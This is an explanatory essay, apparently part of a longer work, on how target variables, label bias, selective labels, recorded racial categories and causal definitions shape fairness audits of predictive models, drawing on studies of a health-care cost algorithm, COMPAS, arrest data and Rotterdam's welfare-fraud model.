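The cause was the target variable. The software was supposed to find patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much their care would cost. Sicker people cost more on average, but among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other explanations, including poorer access to transport, less time off from work or child care, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts both groups'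 costs correctly will, on average, rank Black patients below equally sick White patients.

This software would have passed an ordinary fairness audit, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs. In the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The score was therefore well calibrated for cost. It was still badly calibrated for illness, and predicting cost more accurately would not have helped.

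Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on selection in two ways. First, they simulated a correction to the existing scores by replacing White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. Second, they trained new models, identical except for the label, on the hospital's own data.

| How patients reach the top 3% | Black share of those selected |
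|---|---|
| The commercial score | 17.7% |
| The commercial score after the simulated swap | 46.5% |
| New model predicting total cost | 14.1% |
| New model predicting chronic conditions | 26.7% |

No model produced the 46.5%, the study's best-known number. It comes from a swap that uses each patient's actual illnesses in the year the score was meant to forecast, which nobody could know in advance. The last two rows better show what a developer can achieve by changing the label, and they still differ by a factor of nearly two.

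The doctors did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with the same score would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%.

According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the software's developer, Optum, repeated the analysis and got the same results, but called the researchers' conclusion "misleading". Optum and the researchers then worked together on a new version. The trade journalist Michael Walter reports that retraining the model to predict a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%. Bias here means the extra chronic conditions that Black patients had at the same score, a measure described in *Research Insights*, a US health-policy digest from NIHCM. The figure comes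 from rerunning the analysis, so it doesn't show how many more Black patients hospitals then enrolled.

### A good customer has a credit score above 500

Obermeyer and colleagues could see which target the developer had chosen, but not the meetings that led to the choice. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes such meetings from the inside. One of the two researchers worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company for six months in 2017 and conducted more than 50 interviews during that time. The paper uses pseudonyms for the company and its staff.

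A subsidiary, "CarCorp", collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. Its project manager wanted to improve the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some thought it depended on salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead was someone whom a particular dealer would finance, so the model should match people to dealers.

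That plan failed because few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved. The team turned to credit scores, which influence dealers' decisions, but a federal law barred CarCorp from getting exact scores without each person's consent. It had approximate score ranges for about a tenth of its leads, and suppliers defined those ranges differently. The business analysts then suggested using 500 as a cutoff, because market research and some word of mouth indicated that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of approval. The team had the model predict whether someone's score was above or below 500.

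So a credit range stood in for a dealer's decision, which stood in for whether someone could get finance, which stood in for quality. The model never worked. Many people had credit scores between 476 and 525, on either side of the cutoff, and for them it did barely better than chance. Adding free tax data didn't help. The team considered buying better data but couldn't tell whether it would be useful without buying it first, and the company halted the project.

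The two versions would have treated borrowers differently. Matching would have given almost everyone some chance of reaching a dealer, but it would have reproduced any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. The 500 line might have introduced dealers to people they had tended to overlook, but it would have shut out everyone below it, including people whom some dealer would have accepted. Passi and Barocas don't think either version is clearly fairer. Nobody on the team explicitly discussed which was fairer, and missing data, a privacy rule and the price of a dataset determined what the model would predict.

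### Making do

Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in other projects, but all at the same company. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, about how they had chosen targets in past projects. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making things out of whatever is at hand. The interviewees mostly started with data that someone else had collected for another purpose and looked for something in it that they could use as a target. In textbook social science, by contrast, a researcher defines a construct, designs a test for it and then collects data.

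They judged a possible target by five criteria. Validity was one. The others were whether a model could predict the target well, whether the definition was simple enough to explain and maintain, whether it would carry over to other places, and what it would cost in money and effort. When a target fell short, they used one of five strategies:

- Piggybacking is borrowing a target from an earlier project. One interviewee suggested predicting whether applicants' college grades would average above 3.0, because other admissions teams had done so.
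- Composing combines several outcomes. To measure "academic work ethic", another interviewee took the gap between a student's actual grades and the grades that their test scores would predict.
- Swapping replaces the outcome. A model of diabetes complications was meant to predict heart disease, which proved hard, so its developer switched to kidney disease.
- Bridging uses a cheap measure in place of an expensive one and checks it against the few expensive results available. An online tutoring company estimated reading ability from how students did in an early lesson, then compared the estimates with real test scores from a small number of schools.
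- Refining adjusts a definition bit by bit. One data scientist and a vet went through 20 to 30 rounds to define diseases in animal health records, and accepted that about 10% of the labels would be wrong.

Guerdan and colleagues found that people held some criteria more firmly than others. Several had a hard minimum for accuracy. One would proceed only if the model reached 0.7 on a common scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Nobody seems to have set a similar minimum for validity, and in several projects people lowered the standard as they tried to make the model simpler or more accurate, which Guerdan and colleagues call "standard erosion". The switch from heart to kidney disease made prediction easier partly because the model's inputs were closely related to the new outcome. The data scientist accepted this because the project only demonstrated a method, but said a model for clinical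 use would need more care.

Only one interviewee described abandoning a project over a flaw that no reformulation could fix. The model was meant to detect coeliac disease among all the patients of a general clinic, and it predicted test results well. But doctors had ordered tests only for people who already looked ill, so the model's accuracy on them was weak evidence of how it would perform on everyone else, and this problem would not have shown up in any accuracy figure.

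Some researchers recommend requiring teams to fix the target before training, as a guard against drifting towards whatever works. Guerdan and colleagues object that this would prevent people from learning what their data can support, and suggest setting a minimum standard for each criterion at the start instead. The health-care case gives their view some support, because the problem there was repaired by changing the target after the model was already in use. A rule against changing targets would need an exception for changes that improve validity, and someone would have to judge which changes qualify. The evidence about how often standards slip is thin, since it comes from 15 people recalling their own work, recruited through the researchers' own professional networks.

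### An experiment on drift

Software that trains models automatically, including AI coding tools, lets people try many targets in the time it once took to build one. In *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) tested whether this leads to better targets or merely to targets that are easier to predict.

Guo and colleagues recruited 48 people in science and technology fields who had studied machine learning. In two tasks, one about mental health and the other about academic performance, participants chose a target for a model that would find students in trouble during the Covid-19 pandemic. Each task offered ten yes-or-no survey answers, and participants could use one answer or join two with "or", which makes 55 possible targets. The mental health answers ranged from frequent worry about mental health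 to frequent hand-washing. The researchers had arranged the options so that the less relevant ones were generally easier to predict. They asked participants to consider both relevance and ease of prediction, and let them decide how to balance the two.

The software had four versions. One gave no recommendations and showed only how well each model performed. A second ranked the targets by performance. A third ranked them by relevance, using a language model's estimate of how closely each target's description matched the goal. The fourth showed both numbers and listed first the targets that no other target beat on both. Each person used two versions, and 24 people used each version.

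The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. By convention, 0.8 is large. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the model catches.

| Comparison | Relevance of the chosen target | Sensitivity of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Both numbers, against ranking by performance | 1.34 higher | 1.13 lower |
| Both numbers, against no recommendations | 1.16 higher | 0.84 lower |
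| Ranking by relevance, against ranking by performance | 1.33 higher | 0.84 lower |
| Ranking by relevance, against no recommendations | 1.14 higher | not reported |

People without recommendations started with relevant targets but gradually moved to ones that were easier to predict. They don't seem to have noticed, since participants rated their final choice "moderately relevant" whichever version they had used. Guo and colleagues call this "performance bias" and suspect it arises because a number is easier to optimise for than a judgement. Giving relevance a numerical score as well reduced the bias.

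The grading method accounts for some of this result. The researchers graded choices by the same relevance score that participants saw, so people who followed it were bound to do well. Guo and colleagues therefore graded the choices again using the participants' own judgements of relevance. The gaps between the performance ranking and the two versions with relevance scores shrank to about 0.8 but remained statistically significant. The gap between no recommendations and both numbers fell to 0.75 and was no longer significant. The evidence that a performance ranking leads people to less relevant choices is therefore stronger than the evidence that people make such choices without recommendations.

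The experiment can't show that speed is to blame either, because every version trained models quickly, with no slow version for comparison. The participants were also students, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that experts might hold on to the goal more firmly. However, the experts Guerdan and colleagues interviewed also tended to have a specific number for accuracy and none for validity.

### What a better target can fix

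In the health-care study, a new label greatly reduced the bias without any special fairness technique and without giving the model anyone's race. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that "label biases are fixable", but they had two advantages that not every project has. Most people would agree that a programme for patients with complex health needs should go to the sicker of two patients, and the hospital's records contained diagnoses and laboratory results that could be used to check the cost figures. CarCorp had no comparable record of which borrowers dealers would have accepted.

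Even in health care, "need" has no single agreed measure, as Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge. They also accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, since the programme was partly meant to save money. The patients whom their cost model ranked highest accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for those chosen by the model of chronic conditions, so a hospital that mainly wants to cut its bills could keep predicting cost. The programme is also meant to enrol the people who will benefit most, and the developers assumed that these were the people with the greatest need. But some very ill patients may gain less from a nurse's attention than people who are moderately ill.

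People disagree about what other constructs mean, such as "academic work ethic". The data scientist who measured it found that students with low scores were more willing to copy homework and that the scores matched who later stayed in college, which is real evidence of validity. But a student who works night shifts could have the same gap between grades and test results, and calling that a poor work ethic is a moral judgement that more data wouldn't settle. Jacobs and Wallach note that in some traditions of social science, a measure isn't considered valid until people agree on what the construct means. They follow a more permissive tradition, in which researchers only have to state which meaning they have in mind. This is practical, because otherwise nobody could measure much of what institutions care about, including fairness. But a measure can then be valid for the stated meaning even when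 the people it scores reject that meaning with good reason.

Even when the target fits the goal perfectly, the goal itself can be the problem. Passi and Barocas give the example of American universities that predict how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. Instead of covering a poor student's full tuition with a $20,000 scholarship, a university can split the money among four richer students who might otherwise go elsewhere and who will pay the rest of their fees. The university ends up $240,000 better off over four years. A more valid measure of how applicants respond to price would only make the scheme more effective.

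A better target also does not resolve the conflict between fairness measures. Later health-care guidance, *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias*, defines an unbiased algorithm as one that gives the same score only to patients with the same basic needs. This is close to calibration, with need in place of cost. But in the hospital's sample, Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions and White patients 1.2, so the base rates of serious illness probably differ too. If they do, the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues applies to illness as it did to arrests, and a score calibrated for need will not balance errors between the groups unless it predicts illness perfectly.

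## How do judgements about groups enter the data?

Obermeyer and colleagues could correct the hospital's cost model because the hospital had also recorded how ill its patients were. Courts and benefits offices rarely have a second record like this. They learn of a crime or an overpayment only if somebody looks for and finds it, so their labels reflect earlier decisions about whom to watch. A fairness test also requires somebody to decide which group each person belongs to and record it.

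### What an arrest records

Courts want to know about future crimes, but developers train and test risk scores such as COMPAS on arrests. An arrest depends on what a person did and on what the police did about it. If the police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, the data has label bias, meaning that errors in the labels differ systematically between groups.

The evidence for this is strongest for drugs. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites American surveys suggesting that white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. According to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), many risk tools nevertheless count an arrest for any new offence, including drug offences.

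Some researchers therefore test risk scores only against arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined this remedy using police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 US states. Here the racial gap was reversed, with an arrest following 56% of incidents with a White offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. The gap was widest for aggravated assault (62% against 44%) and robbery (36% against 19%), and small for murder and rape.

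Much of the racial gap in arrest rates came from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, Tennessee, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But 89% of the Memphis offenders were Black, compared with 57% in Nashville, so combining the areas produces a lower arrest rate for Black offenders. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into minor violence against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Whatever the reason, label bias remains after switching to violent crime but changes direction.

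### A perfect model that fails its audit

A small calculation shows what label bias does to an audit. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, of whom 200 commit an offence. Police catch 50% of the offenders in group A and 25% in group B. A model somehow flags exactly the 400 people who offended and nobody else. The auditor, who has only arrest records, finds this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
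| Flagged | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Arrested (positive label) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| Arrested, among those flagged | 100 of 200 (50%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Flagged, among those not arrested | 100 of 900 (11.1%) | 150 of 950 (15.8%) |
| Missed, among those arrested | 0 of 100 | 0 of 50 |

The model made no mistakes, but the auditor reports that a flag is half as reliable in group B and that the model wrongly flags more of that group's innocent members. Both gaps come from the police, because all 250 "false positives" are offenders whom nobody caught.

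Trying to close the gap makes things worse. If nothing in the data predicts which offenders the police will catch, at most 25% of the people flagged in group B will have an arrest record, whichever people the model flags. The developers can achieve predictive parity only by making flags in group A less reliable, for example by flagging 200 innocent people in that group as well as the 200 offenders. Then 100 of the 400 people flagged in group A have an arrest record, and the audit shows 25% in both groups.

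A biased model can also pass a calibration test. Suppose the features reveal who offends and which group each person belongs to. A model trained on these labels will give offenders in group A a score of 50% and offenders in group B a score of 25%, since those are their chances of arrest. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 40%, the model flags every offender in group A and none in group B, although offenders in both groups did the same things.

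### Estimating the crimes that nobody recorded

In practice, auditors don't know who offended, but they can make a rough estimate from surveys. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, started from the records of 10,000 people in Harris County, Texas. They took arrest rates from two national surveys, one that asks people about their own drug use and drink-driving and another that asks victims about other crimes. For each type of crime and each combination of age, sex and race, they divided the number of arrests by the arrest rate to estimate the total number of crimes, so 10 arrests at a rate of 5% imply 200 crimes. They then assigned the unrecorded crimes at random within each group, weighted towards people with more arrests.

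Next they calculated four risk scores that courts and other agencies use, and compared the scores of Black and White people of the same sex and similar age and record. The table shows how much higher Black people scored, as a percentage of each score's range.

| Risk score | Matched on arrests | Matched on estimated crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
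| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The gaps grow because, by these estimates, a White person tends to have committed more crimes than a Black person with the same arrest record. Matching on crimes therefore compares a Black person with a White person who has fewer arrests, and so a lower score.

The pattern held under changes to several assumptions, but some inputs are weak. National arrest rates may be wrong for one Texas county, and no public data show how unrecorded crimes are spread among individuals. The estimates for Hispanic people were too unstable to support a conclusion.

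Label bias also affects which features a model should use. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that adding a feature can make predictions worse, although developers often include every feature they have on the assumption that extra information can't hurt. If Ann and Beth each have two arrests, but police catch half of all offences in Ann's neighbourhood and a quarter in Beth's, then Ann has probably committed about four offences and Beth about eight. Past arrests are partly luck, so Beth will probably commit more offences than Ann in future, but less than twice as many. Police will still catch twice as large a share of offences in Ann's neighbourhood, so Ann will probably be arrested more often. Adding neighbourhood to the model therefore raises Ann's score, which improves the prediction of arrests but worsens the prediction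 of crime.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a rule for such cases. Developers should leave out a feature if, among people who are alike on all the other features, it goes up with the recorded outcome but down with the true one, or the reverse. Developers can check the correlation with the recorded outcome, but they usually have to assume the correlation with the true outcome, which nobody recorded. To apply the rule to 25,918 felony arrests, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate the later offences, and whether location belonged in the model depended on how strongly they assumed location influenced crime.

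### Outcomes that nobody observed

Sometimes there is no label because earlier decisions determine whose outcomes become known. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed a crime if released. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, hiring, policing and financial auditing. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that in child welfare, some outcomes are known only for families that an agency chose to investigate.

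Suppose a court releases 900 of 1,000 defendants in group A and 600 of 1,000 in group B, and police later arrest 20% of the released defendants in each group. Nobody knows how many of the 100 detained defendants in group A or the 400 in group B would have been arrested if released. If none would have been, the base rates are 18% in group A and 12% in group B. If all would have been, they are 28% and 52%. So either group could have the higher base rate.

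The same gap in knowledge undermines audits. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that disparities that depend on the outcome can't be calculated from the data alone. Lenders face this problem when they test a model on the applicants they approved. Research cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) found that such tests systematically misrepresent how accurate and fair the model is for all applicants.

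Developers often fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same recorded features. But a judge may have detained someone for a reason that wasn't recorded. And if judges never release people with a certain kind of record, there are no released defendants to compare them with. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here even when everything relevant is recorded. They propose using cases on which experts consistently agree, which helps if the experts agree because they are right rather than because they share a prejudice.

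The problem can be harder to notice in a benefits office. Investigators never open most files, and if the software stores an unopened file as "no overpayment recorded", a missing label becomes a wrong one. The office could have investigators open some files at random more easily than a court could release defendants at random, but this would take staff time and subject blameless people to checks.

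From 2018 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a welfare-fraud model that was built by the consulting firm Accenture and trained on known cases from past investigations. The city selected people with roughly the top 10% of scores for investigation. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, point out that nobody can tell how far such a model reflects who commits fraud and how far it reflects whom investigators used to suspect. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports tested Rotterdam's model and found that financially struggling mothers who were not Dutch were among the profiles with the highest scores. According to the journalists, the city's own audit documents put the model's accuracy at little better than random selection.

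The model had 315 variables, some of which indirectly indicated group membership. In 2021 the city removed the variable for being a woman but kept the one for a mother's age at the birth of her first child, so most of the model's information about sex could have remained.

### Two beliefs about the same gap

Whether to correct a gap in the records depends on one's beliefs about the people they describe. The computer scientists Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian built a framework around this point. They define a space as a collection of facts about people, together with a measure of how alike any two people are. They distinguish four spaces and illustrate them with college admissions.

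| | Facts about the applicant | What the decision depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Construct spaces (what the college wants to know) | Intelligence, grit | How well the student will do |
| Observed spaces (what it can record) | Test results, essays | Grades after the first year |

Fairness is defined in the construct spaces, because applicants who really are alike should get similar decisions. But the college has only the observed spaces, so it must assume how the two are related. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the records keep applicants in the right positions relative to each other. Another, "we're all equal", is that the groups are essentially alike in the construct space, so a gap between them in the records comes from how people were observed or recorded.

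Each assumption supports a different correction. If a college trusts its records, it should treat applicants with similar records similarly, and adjusting decisions until the groups are admitted at equal rates would be unfair. If it believes the groups are alike, it should make that adjustment, because treating similar records similarly would carry the distortion in the records into its decisions. Demographic parity fits the belief that the groups are alike, while error-rate balance relies on the recorded outcomes being correct. This is why the perfect model above satisfied demographic parity but still appeared to make unequal errors.

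The records can't show which belief is right. In that example, the auditor knows only that police arrested 10% of group A and 5% of group B. Each figure is the share who offended multiplied by the share of offenders whom police caught, and many combinations give the same result:

| | Offended in A | Caught in A | Offended in B | Caught in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The groups are alike | 20% | 50% | 20% | 25% |
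| The records are faithful | 20% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| The records understate the difference | 20% | 50% | 6.25% | 80% |

Collecting more arrest records would not help distinguish the three rows, because all of them produce identical records. Outside evidence, such as victim surveys or random checks, can help, though it requires its own assumptions. The last row shows that the two beliefs in the framework don't cover every possibility, since someone can distrust the records without concluding that the groups are alike.

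"We're all equal" can also be a moral claim. On this reading, groups may differ by the time of the decision, but only because of circumstances, such as the quality of local schools, for which nobody should hold applicants responsible. No data could refute this claim, because it is about responsibility.

Believing that groups are alike does not make the disparities disappear either. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova tested whether the gaps in COMPAS's error rates would vanish if the groups offended equally and only their arrest rates differed. They assumed that white defendants in Broward County reoffended as often as Black defendants, but that police missed more of the white reoffenders. About 12% of the white defendants would then be hidden reoffenders, wrongly labelled as not having reoffended.

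The result depends on how many of these hidden reoffenders COMPAS had flagged. The gap in false positive rates narrows only if it had flagged fewer than about 23% of them, and the gap in false negative rates narrows only if it had flagged more than about 52%. Between those figures, both gaps widen. With ProPublica's counts, if COMPAS had flagged 35% of the hidden reoffenders, the false positive rate for white defendants would fall from 23% to 21% and their false negative rate would rise from 48% to 52%. Flags would also be right for 71% of flagged white defendants and 63% of flagged Black defendants, which would weaken the company's defence that its flags were about equally reliable for both groups.

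### Who recorded the group?

The COMPAS calculations also rely on a column for race, which came from the Broward County Sheriff's Office. Jeff Larson of ProPublica told Hanna, Denton and colleagues that he didn't know how the office had classified people (*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, 2019). Police forces may ask people their race, judge it by appearance or copy it from a state record. A person's recorded race can even change between records in a single jurisdiction.

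Hanna and colleagues argue that careless record-keeping is only part of the problem. Race is a social category that institutions created and keep changing, so the column has no underlying trait to measure. American citizenship law, for example, reserved naturalisation largely for "free white persons" for more than a century. In 1922 the Supreme Court turned down Takao Ozawa, who was born in Japan, because he was not Caucasian. A year later it turned down Bhagat Singh Thind, who was born in India, ruling that he was not white, even though he was Caucasian. Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, use this history to argue that a racial label records how somebody classified a person at a particular time and place.

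The word "race" can therefore refer to several different measurements, and Hanna and colleagues match them to different uses:

| What the record contains | How someone obtains it | What it may suit |
|---|---|---|
| Self-classification | The person ticks a box on a form | Disease rates, population change |
| Observed race | Another person decides | Discrimination, criminal justice |
| Reflected race | The person reports how others see them | Perceived discrimination |
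| Phenotype | Someone rates skin colour, hair or features | Discrimination, including within one racial category |

These measurements can differ for the same person. If police stop people who look Black to them, an audit based on how people describe themselves will miss some of those stops. Similarly, software that predicts gender from a face usually allows only two answers and assumes that gender is visible, so it misclassifies many transgender and non-binary people.

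Benthall and Haynes argue that a system that ignores race will reproduce racial inequality, while one that uses racial categories makes them seem more natural and permanent. They propose that software draw on appearance, class and ancestry to find groups of people who live apart from each other or move in separate social networks. Fairness tests would then compare those groups instead of races. Hanna and colleagues object that race still affects people's lives when a dataset leaves it out, that groups based on housing may not suit a court or a school, and that people will read the new groups as races anyway. Benthall and Haynes also suggest recording with every racial label who assigned it, when and in what circumstances, which is a more modest change and easier to adopt.

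### Asking people or guessing

Many institutions don't record race. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, compare three ways to obtain this data. Asking people probably gives the most accurate answers, but many won't reply unless they see a good reason to. Paying staff to label race from photographs or files covers more people but is less accurate, and it costs too much for large datasets. Inferring race statistically is cheap and common, but it carries the greatest risk of error when used alone.

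A widely used American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, infers race from a person's surname and postcode. Suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname are White and 40% are Black, and that a postcode contains 1 in 1,000 of the country's White residents and 4 in 1,000 of its Black residents. The relative weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black. The estimated chance that a person with that surname in that postcode is Black is therefore 1.6 / (0.6 + 1.6), or 73%.

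Errors in this estimate change the audit's results. For example, a model might wrongly flag 10% of one group and 20% of another group of the same size. If the inference randomly puts a fifth of each group into the other, the auditor will measure 12% and 18%, so a 10-point gap shrinks to 6 points. Errors that follow a pattern can also exaggerate a gap. The method is likely to miss Black people who live in mostly white areas. If the model also flags them less often than other Black people, the group the auditor classifies as Black will have a higher flag rate than Black people overall.

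The method is also limited to the six categories of the US census. For example, it groups Asian Americans with Pacific Islanders, although health and education researchers have tried to separate them because the combined figures hide disadvantaged subgroups.

### Fair to each group, unfair to the combinations

Even accurate categories can hide a disparity if an auditor checks them one at a time. Suppose the benefits office's model wrongly flags these numbers of people, out of 100 innocent applicants in each cell:

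| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in the country | 5 | 15 | 20 of 200 |
| Born abroad | 15 | 5 | 20 of 200 |
| Total | 20 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 40 of 400 |

Audits by sex and by birthplace each find a wrong-flag rate of 10% for both groups. Yet men born abroad and women born in the country are three times as likely to be wrongly flagged as everyone else. An intersectional audit, which compares groups defined by several attributes at once, would find this difference. It would also fit the Rotterdam case, where the tests pointed to mothers with a migrant background and little money rather than to women in general.

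Combining categories quickly produces small groups. Five racial categories, two sexes and three age bands make 30 groups. In the benefits office's original test, 340 applicants born abroad had a negative label, and the model wrongly flagged 15.9% of them. The usual 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way. If only 20 of those applicants were young single mothers, the margin for the same rate would be about 16 points, so the office couldn't distinguish a serious problem from chance.

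When Zilka and colleagues divided their sample by sex and age, some estimates were much less precise than others. For the violent-crime score, replacing arrests with estimated crimes raised the Black–White gap among men over 30 by 4.2 points, give or take 0.7. Among women under 30, the increase was 2.7 points, give or take 3.5. An auditor can merge small groups, which may hide the people most at risk, or wait for more cases while the model stays in use.

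### The risks of collecting the data

More data about group membership would make these tests more reliable, and missing data can do harm. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, many American state and local authorities didn't record patients' race, which largely hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were. But the people an audit is supposed to protect may also have the most to fear from such records.

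Andrus and Villeneuve describe how someone who obtains such records can use them to discriminate, and how an institution can put them to a new use that the people in them never agreed to. In 2019, for example, the US government built a tool called PATTERN that used demographic data and criminal histories to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and guide their rehabilitation. In March 2020 it told the Bureau of Prisons to use the tool to decide who could move to home confinement during the pandemic. Whole communities are also at risk, because a company that holds the data can choose the definition of fairness that its product meets.

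Technical protections help with some of this. An outside organisation can hold the sensitive data, or encryption can let a company calculate group totals without seeing anyone's answers. K-anonymity merges categories until no person has a unique combination of values. This protects people in small groups, but it also removes the detail that an intersectional audit needs.

Such methods protect people's identities but don't give them a say in how others use the data. Andrus and Villeneuve therefore favour data trusts and cooperatives, in which people pool their data voluntarily and decide together, or through a trustee, who may use it and for what. A community could then choose its own categories and its own test of fairness. Andrus and Villeneuve acknowledge that companies have little reason to take part unless someone makes them.

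### Would the decision have been different for a man?

Instead of comparing groups, an auditor could ask whether the benefits office would have flagged a particular woman if she had been a man. Matt Kusner and colleagues turned this kind of question into a definition in 2017. Under counterfactual fairness, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. For someone in group a with recorded features x,

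P(Ŷ<sub>G←a</sub>(U) = 1 | X = x, G = a) = P(Ŷ<sub>G←b</sub>(U) = 1 | X = x, G = a).

Ŷ is the model's decision, where 1 means a flag. U stands for background facts about the person that don't depend on group membership. G←b means the modeller sets the group to b.

The calculation needs a causal model, a set of equations describing what influences what. The modeller estimates U from the person's record, changes the group, and recalculates everything the group influences, including the decision. Counterfactual fairness therefore lets other parts of the record change with the group. If being a woman has lowered someone's income, the calculation gives her a higher income as a man.

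The standard example of such a model describes graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to competitive ones. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose work underlies most of these methods, represents the case with two equations. Department choice depends on sex, D = f(S), and admission depends on both, A = g(S, D). A modeller can then separate the direct effect of sex on admission, which Pearl treats as intentional discrimination, from the indirect effect through department choice. The modeller isolates the direct effect by holding the department constant and changing only the sex stated on the application. The basic version of counterfactual fairness counts both effects. Other versions exempt some indirect effects, so someone has to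 decide whether to exempt the effect through department choice.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, reject the way these causal models treat sex. The equations assume modularity, meaning that a modeller can change one mechanism without changing the others. This makes sense only if sex is a bodily trait that precedes and causes things like department choice. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what it means to be a woman in a given society.

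If a society steers girls away from mathematics, a modeller can delete the link between sex and department and keep the variable called "sex". But without this steering and everything like it, sex would be only a physical difference, like having size 8 feet. Treating people badly because of their shoe size would be irrational or mean, but it wouldn't be wrong in the distinctive way that sex discrimination is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would replace causal diagrams with diagrams of what makes up a social category, so that people can debate which of those things an institution may act on. This makes the moral question explicit, but it doesn't give an auditor a test to run.

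Pearl and several philosophers of science reject the statisticians' slogan "no causation without manipulation", holding that something can be a cause even if nobody can change it. Their argument doesn't address Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection that the imagined change is incoherent rather than impractical.

A better reply is to change something smaller than race or sex. Researchers have sent employers matching applications under different names, which changes what the employer believes about the applicant without changing the applicant's life. The social scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow generalise this by treating race as a "bundle of sticks", some of which an experimenter can change. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think most interpretations of such experiments repeat the original mistake. Even so, an employer who calls back fewer applicants with one set of names has treated them differently,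 and that finding doesn't depend on a theory of what race is.

This reply works for a single decision by someone who sees a name or a face. But counterfactual fairness involves a whole life, including which jobs, addresses and children a woman would have had as a man. Modellers have to write equations for all of this, often using assumptions they can't test, a problem that Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova warn about for causal approaches in general. Two modellers with the same data can therefore disagree about whether a decision was fair.

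## Which modelling choices carry value judgements?

Suppose the benefits office has settled on its target, records and groups. Two competent developers given the same file will still build different models, and the office will then investigate different people. Some of the developers' choices are purely technical, but others depend on how bad someone thinks each kind of mistake is.

### Accepting a conclusion that might be wrong

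The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements when they accept hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want far more certainty that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

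In 2000 Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research. In one of her cases, pathologists examined the same rat liver slides from a study of the pollutant dioxin and disagreed about which showed tumours. A pathologist who counts borderline slides as tumours, a judgement made before anyone tests a hypothesis, is less likely to pass a dangerous chemical and more likely to condemn a safe one.

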